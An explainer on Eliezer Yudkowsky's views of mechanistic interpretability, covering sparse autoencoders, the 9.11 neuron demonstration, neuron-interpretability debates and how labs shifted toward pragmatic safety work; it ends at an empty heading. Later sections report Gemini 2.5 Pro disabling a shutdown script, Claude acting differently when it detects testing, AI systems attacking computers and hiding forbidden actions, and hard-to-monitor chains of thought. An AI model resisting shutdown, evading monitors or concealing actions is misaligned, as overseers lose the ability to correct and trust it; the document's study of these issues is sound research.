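# Eliezer Yudkowsky on mechanistic interpretability

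## What is mechanistic interpretability, and why does Yudkowsky praise it?

Mechanistic interpretability, usually shortened to "interpretability", is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind ChatGPT and almost every other prominent AI system of the 2020s. Engineers write the training procedure, which sets billions of numbers through small automatic adjustments. Those numbers determine what the network does, but nobody writes down what any of them means. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the network is computing with them.

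Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes all of humanity at every kind of thinking. In *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he argued that developers are not on course to give such a system goals that allow for human survival, and that a system without such goals would very likely wipe people out. He has a low opinion of most research meant to prevent this, but interpretability is one of the few exceptions.

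### Weights, activations and features

Training fixes a network's weights, also called parameters. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion of them, which is what the "8B" stands for. The weights stay the same whatever a user types. Activations are the numbers the network produces while it processes one particular input, and they change with every word. A single artificial neuron shows how the two fit together. It takes a list of incoming numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. With one common choice of function, the neuron's activation is

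a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's and b are weights and the x's are activations from the layer before. When the sum is negative the neuron outputs zero. When the sum is large, researchers say that the neuron fires strongly.

Most interpretability work looks at activations rather than weights. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain the difference in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a 2025 page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that activations are relevant to what an AI is thinking, while weights are relevant to the harder question of why it is thinking that.

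A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that represents something, such as a date or a place. Researchers can't read a network just by labelling its neurons one at a time, because a single neuron can respond to several features. In one well-studied image classifier, for example, one neuron fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

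Geometry allows a network to represent more features than it has neurons. Each feature can be thought of as a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. A space with n axes has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but when n is large it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features on nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only a little, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. This is usually the case, because any one feature, such as one for Bible verses, is irrelevant to most sentences.

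A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first, and it rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here each d is a direction, each f says how active that direction is, and m is usually much larger than the number of neurons. In the standard early version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, where x̂ is the rebuilt copy of x:

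‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises activity, so it pushes most of the f's to zero and leaves only a few directions to account for any one word. The number λ sets the trade-off between the two terms, and raising it leaves fewer directions active at once but makes the copy worse. Researchers then read the texts that activate a given direction and try to name it.

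Much of this work comes from Chris Olah and the groups around him. Olah worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, and in 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At OpenAI, his group traced the weights between neurons in the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron and found small working parts that a person can follow. For instance, neurons for wheels and car windows feed into a neuron that detects whole cars.

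At Anthropic, his team turned to language models. In October 2023 it published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a sparse autoencoder to split 512 neurons of a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the result to lay readers in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. He wrote that, for safety, it would be nice to look inside an AI and see whether its algorithm is closer to "do the thing" or to "trick the humans into thinking I'm doing the thing".

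By May 2024 the team had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When the researchers set the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Olah still saw much work ahead. That July, he published an essay titled "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

### The 9.11 demonstration

The interpretability work that Yudkowsky has praised most warmly came from Transluce, a much smaller, independent research lab that opened in October 2024. In their opening letter, the founders promised open-source, AI-driven tools for understanding AI systems, which outsiders could check and improve. Transluce had tools for investigating mistakes like one that people were sharing online that year. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, language models picked 9.11, and users who asked for an explanation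 got further arguments for the wrong answer.

Most of the work was done before anyone typed the question. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described each of the nearly 460,000 neurons in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they gathered the passages of text on which it fired most strongly. Other researchers had done this before, but the team also trained a second language model to turn such evidence into a short English description, which was new. That model has only eight billion parameters, so it takes little compute to run, and its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. The method describes neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder.

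The researchers asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it wrongly answered 9.11. They then looked up which neurons had fired strongly, especially on the word "bigger", and read their descriptions in the catalogue. Some of the strongest had to do with the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. This makes sense of the mistake, since September 11 comes after September 9, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses while Llama worked on the question, it answered correctly.

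That final step, suppressing the neurons, provides most of the evidence. Many neurons fire when a model processes "9.11", and labeling one as related to scripture proves little, because it can fire without affecting the answer. If suppressing the neurons changes the answer, they had something to do with it, provided that silencing the same number of unrelated neurons leaves the answer wrong. The demonstration concerns only the error, and doesn't show how the model compares two decimals correctly. Suppression also leaves the weights unchanged, so the confusion can return as soon as the researchers stop holding the activations down.

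Yudkowsky watched the demonstration in person, given by people he describes as friends or acquaintances. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, he recalls that he "started applauding, hard" the moment it ended. He had never seen anyone "directly debug an LLM thought", meaning find an influence inside a large language model's numbers and remove it to fix a problem. He allowed that somebody might have done something like it earlier, in a company lab or in published work. His caution was sensible, because Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge work that spring was similar, although it added a strange behaviour to a model, while Transluce traced and removed an existing fault.

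Yudkowsky qualified his praise, which was as much for the difficulty of the work as for its result. He wrote that any programmer could have fixed the same fault in a five-line Python program without months of ingenious research. He also pointed out that knowing roughly what a great many neurons respond to is different from knowing everything about what a single neuron means.

### Praise from 2021 to 2025

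By the time of the demonstration, Yudkowsky had been speaking well of interpretability for at least three years. In early September 2021 he answered questions in an online chat with a group of mostly anonymous invitees, and MIRI later published the log as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. When one participant asked how he felt about the AI safety community and its growth, he replied, "Very grim," and then listed the people whose work he thought worth naming, including Olah.

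Yudkowsky both criticized and praised Olah's work, though people tend to quote only one or the other. He predicted that Olah "is going to get far too little done far too late." He pictured a future in which researchers face a dangerous AGI and can offer only an "interesting visualized pattern in the attention of the key-value matrices in layer 47", when they need to know "was the AGI plotting to kill us or not". (Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from one word to another.) But he also said that Olah is doing work "on a pathway to anything important at all", and that this "makes him exceptional in the field."

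Yudkowsky praised the direction of Olah's work, though he was pessimistic about its speed, and he praised few others in the field. He credited Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, with trying to have foundational ideas, but considered all of them wrong. He thought Stuart Armstrong had done good work on formalising the problem of an AI that lets people shut it down, and that a few people who had worked with MIRI had come up with useful notions "here and there". He called everything else "a vast desert" of work that he found fake, pointless or predictable.

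When a participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones, Yudkowsky did not dispute it. He suspected that they disagreed because the objector expected AGI to arrive later and alignment to be easier. "Too late" is therefore a judgement about how much time is left, and someone who expects decades more of research could accept everything he said about Olah's direction without sharing his pessimism.

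Another exchange in the same chat helps explain why Yudkowsky cares about reading networks. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed making AI safe through mathematical proof, with hardware that would run a program only if it came with a proof that it stays within set limits. Yudkowsky replied that one can prove things about a network's arithmetic, such as how large its rounding errors can get, without learning anything about "what a mind is trying to do, or not trying to do". Rounding errors were not the danger, and a proof about an AI's intentions would have to refer to those intentions, which nobody could locate in the "giant inscrutable vectors". Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers mean, although Yudkowsky told Omohundro that a more legible kind of AI would still leave hard problems unsolved.

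The gap came up again in February 2023, when Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. According to the *Full Transcript*, he put the danger from ChatGPT at zero, and one of the hosts asked how he could know. All the evidence he gave came from outside the system. He said that people kept finding prompts that improved ChatGPT's work, but only slightly each time, and that where it failed to predict what a person would say next, the missing ability was probably "not in the giant inscrutable matrices". This is a reasonable way to judge a weak system with no reason to hide anything, but a poor way to judge one that might be concealing an ability, and there a way to look inside would be very useful.

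By 2025 Yudkowsky's tone was warmer. "We are fans of this field," he and Soares wrote in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, comparing interpretability researchers to biochemists who take apart an enormously complicated organism that came with no documentation. They praised the field as a whole, whereas in 2021 he had praised one man, and they added a recommendation about money. They were still pessimistic, guessing on the same page that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it would need to be.

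### The billion-dollar advice

Yudkowsky and Soares write that about a decade earlier they had told an unnamed major philanthropic foundation that it absolutely should spend a billion dollars on interpretability research if it could figure out how. The foundation did not do so. "We would still advocate for spending that billion dollars today!" they add. If that date is right, they gave the advice around 2015, when the field had little to show, so they could hardly have based it on results. Olah was then at Google, helping to make the first DeepDream pictures, which exaggerate whatever a network detects in a photograph.

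Yudkowsky and Soares argue that outsiders could scale up interpretability much more easily than MIRI's own, more theoretical research, because a grantmaker has a better chance of telling good work from bad. Researchers with proven records in other areas could also move into it quickly if someone paid them enough. In a note, they add that interpretability attracts people with credentials that a bureaucracy can recognise, so a foundation could fund it without first solving the problem of "giving money to weirdos", which they think defeats most attempts to fund daring basic research. They concede that this is a theory from the outside, and they are hardly neutral about it, having spent years applying to such funders.

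All this seems to conflict with what Yudkowsky has said about funding AI safety in general. In the 2021 chat, a few lines after praising Olah, he said that "throwing more money at this problem does not obviously help", because it only produces more low-quality work. In the 2022 list on the MIRI site, he went further, saying that the same sum, a billion dollars, would yield mostly noise if put into AI safety, because the field has no reliable way of recognising real progress.

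The reason he and Soares give for their interpretability advice resolves much of the conflict. The 2022 complaint is that nobody can tell good safety research from bad, so new money goes to whatever looks publishable. They say the two are easiest to tell apart in interpretability. The 9.11 demonstration supports this, because a grant officer who knows no mathematics can watch the researchers suppress the Bible-verse neurons and see the answer change, and a rival lab can download the same model and try it too. There is no comparable test for, say, a theory of how an ideally rational agent should reason about itself.

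Part of the conflict remains. Yudkowsky did not exempt interpretability in either the chat or the list when he dismissed the value of more money, even though by his own later account he had been recommending a billion dollars for it since about 2015. He may have been speaking loosely about the field as a whole. A more serious problem is that interpretability work is easy to judge on only one of the questions a funder has to ask. An outsider can check whether researchers have correctly explained why a model gets a sum wrong. It is much harder to check whether a thousand such explanations bring anyone closer to knowing if a superintelligence is plotting against its makers, and on that question the grantmaker faces the same difficulty Yudkowsky described in AI safety in 2022. He complained in the 2021 chat that people choose projects they know will succeed and end in a publishable paper. A billion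 dollars given to researchers with recognisable credentials, for results that a committee can verify, could easily fund many such projects.

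## How much do researchers understand of what happens inside an AI?

Yudkowsky has said for years that researchers do not understand what happens inside an AI. In *AGI Ruin*, in June 2022, he wrote that "we've got no idea what's actually going on" inside the matrices. In the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares asked whether experts understand what is going on inside AIs and answered "No." They then made that answer more exact by comparing neural networks with a machine that people did understand.

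### The Deep Blue standard

Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, contained some numbers and generated many more as it ran. Yudkowsky and Soares write that its engineers could have explained every one of them.

They use "explanation" to mean more than a label. A biochemist might correctly say, "We think this protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease," while knowing little about what else the protein does. Deep Blue's engineers could have given the whole meaning of a number in the program, and they had a fair idea of what the program would do differently if somebody changed that number. Transluce's labels for neurons, such as the one for Bible verses, give partial knowledge like the biochemist's.

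Yudkowsky and Soares write that all the work on interpretability so far has achieved "not even one-thousandth" of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had of their machine. They say they did not calculate this figure but stand by it. Nobody has proposed a unit for understanding, so the figure is best read as emphasizing how little researchers understand.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think biologists know more about living things than interpretability researchers know about AI, even though AI researchers can read every number in a network at any moment and biologists can't read off the position of every atom in a cell. They attribute the difference partly to biology being older and better funded, and partly to interpretability being hard.

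An explanation has to be at the right level, so having all the numbers is not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend. Somebody who asks how it works wants to hear about gears. An answer about quantum fields would be true, and in principle complete, but it wouldn't help them understand the differential. In the same way, a person can know everything about an AI's transistors, architecture and training procedure and still be unable to explain why it did something its developers never intended. Engineers understand how they make these systems, but that knowledge is at too low a level to explain such behavior.

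### The claim that the problem was "resolved"

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that this problem had been solved. The firm wrote that advocates of AI safety rules often describe models as a "black box", but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not name the advancements. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim at a US Senate forum.

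Interpretability researchers rejected the claim, though they could have taken the credit. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false". When pressed, Casado admitted that it was false. The programmer John Carmack had signed the statement, along with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and more than a dozen others. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue." As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government.

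Many others in the field agree with Yudkowsky that researchers don't understand what happens inside an AI. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that people have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why a model acts as it does, even when it is only summarising a document.

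### Is "no idea" too strong?

Some of Yudkowsky's critics say his statements lack Amodei's qualifier, "at a specific or precise level". They object that he treats knowledge as all or nothing, when researchers plainly know some things about what networks compute. His defenders answer that nobody could write out by hand the algorithms that a large model has learned. That is an oddly demanding test of understanding, since neuroscientists know a good deal about brains even though nobody could build one by hand.

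Nanda described this more carefully in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He said neural networks are "only kind of a black box", because researchers know exactly what happens mathematically and "just don't know what it means". This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about levels of explanation. The 2022 claim of "no idea" is false if taken literally, and the 2025 figure of "one-thousandth" is easier to defend because it allows for some progress.

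Another objection is that the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" suggests that matrices are the problem and that developers should build AI out of something else. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, argues that nothing better is likely to exist. Every known generally intelligent system, whether an animal brain or a large model, consists of a huge number of simple connected units, and decades of hand-written programs never came close to general intelligence. Matrices are the easiest of these systems to study because all their operations happen in step and anyone can copy the numbers. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection between them can be a major undertaking.

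The essay also attributes most of the difficulty to the subject matter. A model that predicts human writing well has to represent nearly everything people write about, so any system that did this equally well would be about as hard to read. If this is right, Deep Blue is a poor guide to what developers could build instead, since its engineers could explain every number only because chess is small enough for people to write the program themselves. But the argument only compares current models with possible alternatives. It gives no reason to think that anyone understands the matrices now, and the essay concedes that a lack of more readable alternatives could be very bad news.

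### Cammarata's essay

The most direct challenge to Yudkowsky's low estimate is Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in the largest open models. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and previously worked with Olah at OpenAI. Together they helped convince the field that neurons are tangled, so the essay largely corrects his own work.

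The cat-and-car neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 was their best-known evidence and became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata takes back a second piece of evidence, a circuit he and Olah found in 2019 in which a signal for cars appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit, and as far as he knows nobody has published one.

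These are reinterpretations of old cases, and a sceptic could dispute them. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1's last layer is stronger evidence because it includes an experiment. Researchers who first studied that layer could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata trained new versions of the same size on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. He found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

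He then varied the network's size across a 300-fold range. If superposition were the cause, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things. Instead, neurons in the smaller networks responded to broader categories. A smaller network had a single neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as growth, in which a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it a random mixture.

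His evidence for language models is more tentative. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he and his colleagues now estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These percentages count each neuron twice, once for its positive values and once for its negative values, because neurons in recent language models can take large values in either direction.

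Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker activations a researcher examines. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people around him. Cammarata kept a rough figure in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

### The replies

The essay spread quickly. Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised it. One commenter joked that it was "news so good even eliezer will have to lower his pdoom", where "pdoom" is his estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.

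Other researchers were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier, Newsroom America reports. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that, in his view, it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture and that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, a limit one-tenth of Yudkowsky's figure of one-thousandth.

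Two studies published in November partly counter the charge that the essay was a hunch. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic rather than from Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

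One neuron in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it matters to judge neurons by their outputs rather than their inputs. It is active when the model processes a question about a password-cracking program or one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. The catalogue by Choi and colleagues, which Transluce had used in its demonstration, describes this neuron without mentioning John.

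The second study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, was Goodfire's own, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested in a newer Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also silenced neurons and then substituted values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They found that most neurons have one dominant role, though some are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have unrelated roles.

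These results go beyond the biochemist's "may be implicated in", since a description that predicts behaviour is more informative than an association. They still fall short of how well engineers understood Deep Blue. The simulation covers only strong activations, and even for those a good part of the effect is missing, whereas an engineer's explanation of a number in Deep Blue would have been complete.

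Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they are shares of different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose job a person can name. Hilton is talking about a model's inner workings as a whole, including how neurons combine. Cammarata calls it an open question how much these combinations matter.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or part of a word) to predict text almost as well as they do with all their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person could have an accurate label for each of these neurons and still not know why the model produced its next word. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the labels may still be too low-level.

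Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities in a way that is consistent with this worry. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

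### Predicting a thought in advance

In a post on X in mid-October 2026, Yudkowsky said he wanted researchers to understand an AI well enough to predict its thoughts where they differ from human thought, as he expects them to in minds he considers alien. This is different from a full account of every number in the AI. Understanding each part of a system doesn't by itself let anyone predict what the whole will do. Even Deep Blue's builders could not have said which move it would play without running it, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

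Cammarata's essay bears on this test only indirectly, because its explanations come after the fact. The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense once somebody has traced it, but few people would have guessed it beforehand. Cammarata does describe the kind of surprise to expect, a neuron growing into something nearby, and researchers could use that to make predictions about neurons they have not yet examined.

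Tigges and colleagues made real predictions, but mostly about single neurons, ordinary text and ideas that people already have, such as Colorado. Descriptions in familiar terms are likely to work best where the model's concepts match human ones, and Yudkowsky is asking about the concepts that don't match. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) contrasts Goodfire's results with the field's original hope of anticipating harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, including the behaviour of models not yet built. However, in one of Goodfire's tests, a model used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This shows that a description can hold for text nobody has seen, though each one still covers a single neuron.

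The second half of the Anthropic study comes closest to Yudkowsky's test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals and found that this helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. But researchers had trained those behaviours into the models, so they knew there was something to find. To pass Yudkowsky's test, an auditor would have to examine an ordinary model, name an inhuman way of thinking that nobody had yet observed in it, and then see the model think that way.

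## Can interpretability catch up with AI capabilities?

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that interpretability was moving too slowly. In the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares guess that the field has come only 1/50th to 1/5,000th of the way to where it could "tackle the big problems in AI". They also guess that in early 2025 it had around 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as all the work on making AI more capable. They add that each new generation of models is typically much more complex than the last, so it is "hard to see interpretability ever catching up at the current pace".

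They give no calculation for these figures, but the staffing guess can be roughly checked. Wiblin, introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If 300 interpretability researchers are 0.1% of the capabilities workforce, that workforce has 300,000 people, which is believable only if it includes people like chip designers and data-centre engineers. Together, the staffing and funding guesses imply that capabilities work has ten times as much money per person as interpretability does, probably because so much of that money buys computing power.

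Interpretability research may soon get more money. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about an acquisition or partnership. But the 0.01% ratio will rise only if interpretability budgets grow faster than spending on capabilities.

### How long would it take?

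Nobody has measured the growth rates involved, but a hypothetical example shows how much the jump in complexity matters. Suppose that understanding doubles every year and that the amount safety requires stays fixed. A field that starts at 1/50 of that amount needs log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings, which take as many years. A field that starts at 1/5,000 needs about 12.3 years. The two ends of Yudkowsky and Soares's range differ by a factor of 100, but that adds less than seven years.

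Now let the target grow as well. If understanding multiplies by g each year, the requirement multiplies by h, and the field starts at 1/R of the way, then

years to catch up = log R / log(g/h)

With understanding still doubling every year (g = 2), the answers are:

| Yearly growth in what safety requires | Years, starting from 1/50 | Years, starting from 1/5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 12.3 |
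| 50% | 13.6 | 29.6 |
| 80% | 37 | 81 |
| 100% | never | never |

In the last row, the field doubles its understanding every year but stays at 1/50 indefinitely. If a billion dollars bought a one-time tenfold gain, the field would move to 1/5 and stay there. Closing the gap requires a lasting change in one of the growth rates.

It isn't clear that the requirement grows this fast. Larger models are more complicated. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model must keep about twenty times as many neurons active as the smallest. But once researchers have automated a method, they can often apply it to a bigger model by paying for more computing power, without needing a new idea.

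### Why nobody can measure the gap

The real growth rates are unknown partly because researchers have no agreed measure of understanding, and different measures give very different rates. Anthropic's team had extracted about 4,000 features from a tiny model in October 2023 and tens of millions from a commercial one by May 2024. Measured by the number of features, understanding grew several thousandfold in seven months. That would be enough to close most or all of even the 1/5,000 gap, but nobody thinks this happened.

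Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, gave a less favorable assessment of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bushnaq estimated that when the activations at one layer of a language model are replaced with an SAE's copy of them, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda agreed that this seemed true but thought SAEs could be useful anyway, and added that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

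*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, concedes that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding. It reports that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest metrics anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

The essay still argues that there has been progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. At 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out the model's ordinary neurons. The OpenAI group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but to do this it trained new models designed to be readable. The essay suggests that the field could produce an interpretable version of GPT-1,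 which OpenAI released in 2018.

Anthropic's work on reading a network like a computer program is at a similar stage. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied interference weights in a one-layer model. These are large weights that seem to connect two features but are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. They arise because features share space, and they can mislead anyone who tries to read the weights directly, even when each feature is clear.

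### Amodei's race

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei accepted that AI was ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly. He called this "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and argued that interpretability could win.

Amodei's optimism came from recent results. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could trace a language model's thoughts. By the time of the essay, Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude's steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In another experiment, one team planted a fault in a model and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He hoped this work would lead to an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power.

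Amodei's figures are closer to Yudkowsky's than his tone suggests. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, Anthropic had found at most 3% of them, or about 1/33, which is only a little better than the top of Yudkowsky and Soares's range. That share also counts only the concepts that had been named. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and his researchers had traced a small number by hand.

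Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected the full MRI later, and would "bet strongly" on it arriving within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and worried that interpretability might not have enough time. He wanted more researchers in the field, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to China. The controls might give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability. But if the AI arrived at the early end of his estimate, even two extra years would run out before 2030, the start of his range for the MRI.

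As of December 2026, Anthropic has not reached the 2027 goal. The company runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What DeepMind gave up

Google DeepMind's team had changed course a year before. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues announced that they had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. In their new approach, which they call pragmatic interpretability, they pick a problem that matters for safety, find a version of it that they can test on today's models, and use whatever method works.

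Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they could put any activation into a readable form. The team made the autoencoders' copies of activations more accurate, but nobody could say how useful a given improvement was. The researchers learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a detector built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model.

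Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they were not looking for, including a hidden goal that others had trained into a model and signs that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Nanda's team concluded that the tool was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

A case from Anthropic shows what the team wanted instead. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Lindsey's group found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out how simple the method was. Sparse autoencoders did no better on the same problem.

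Some of DeepMind's new work doesn't involve looking inside the model. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and concluded that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Nanda and his colleagues say that their broader approach is not mechanistic interpretability, and that the label doesn't matter to them.

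### Why Anthropic followed

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too was shifting from pursuing full understanding to nearer-term safety work. Lindsey lists two main applications: catching misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also kept some basic research, such as work on how models generalise from their training.

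Part of the reason was that investigators wanted to know what Claude and other AI systems had been "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Chains of thought are also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a problem for investigations like DeepMind's shutdown study, which worked because Gemini wrote its confusion down. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point about new generations of models, since progress in capabilities is weakening the easiest method for seeing what a model is doing. Interpretability researchers have to replace that method while still working on the problems they hadn't already solved.

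In one of the new tools, the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic trains Claude to translate its activations into readable text. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the translation can include thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text.

### A confirmed forecast or a cheaper route?

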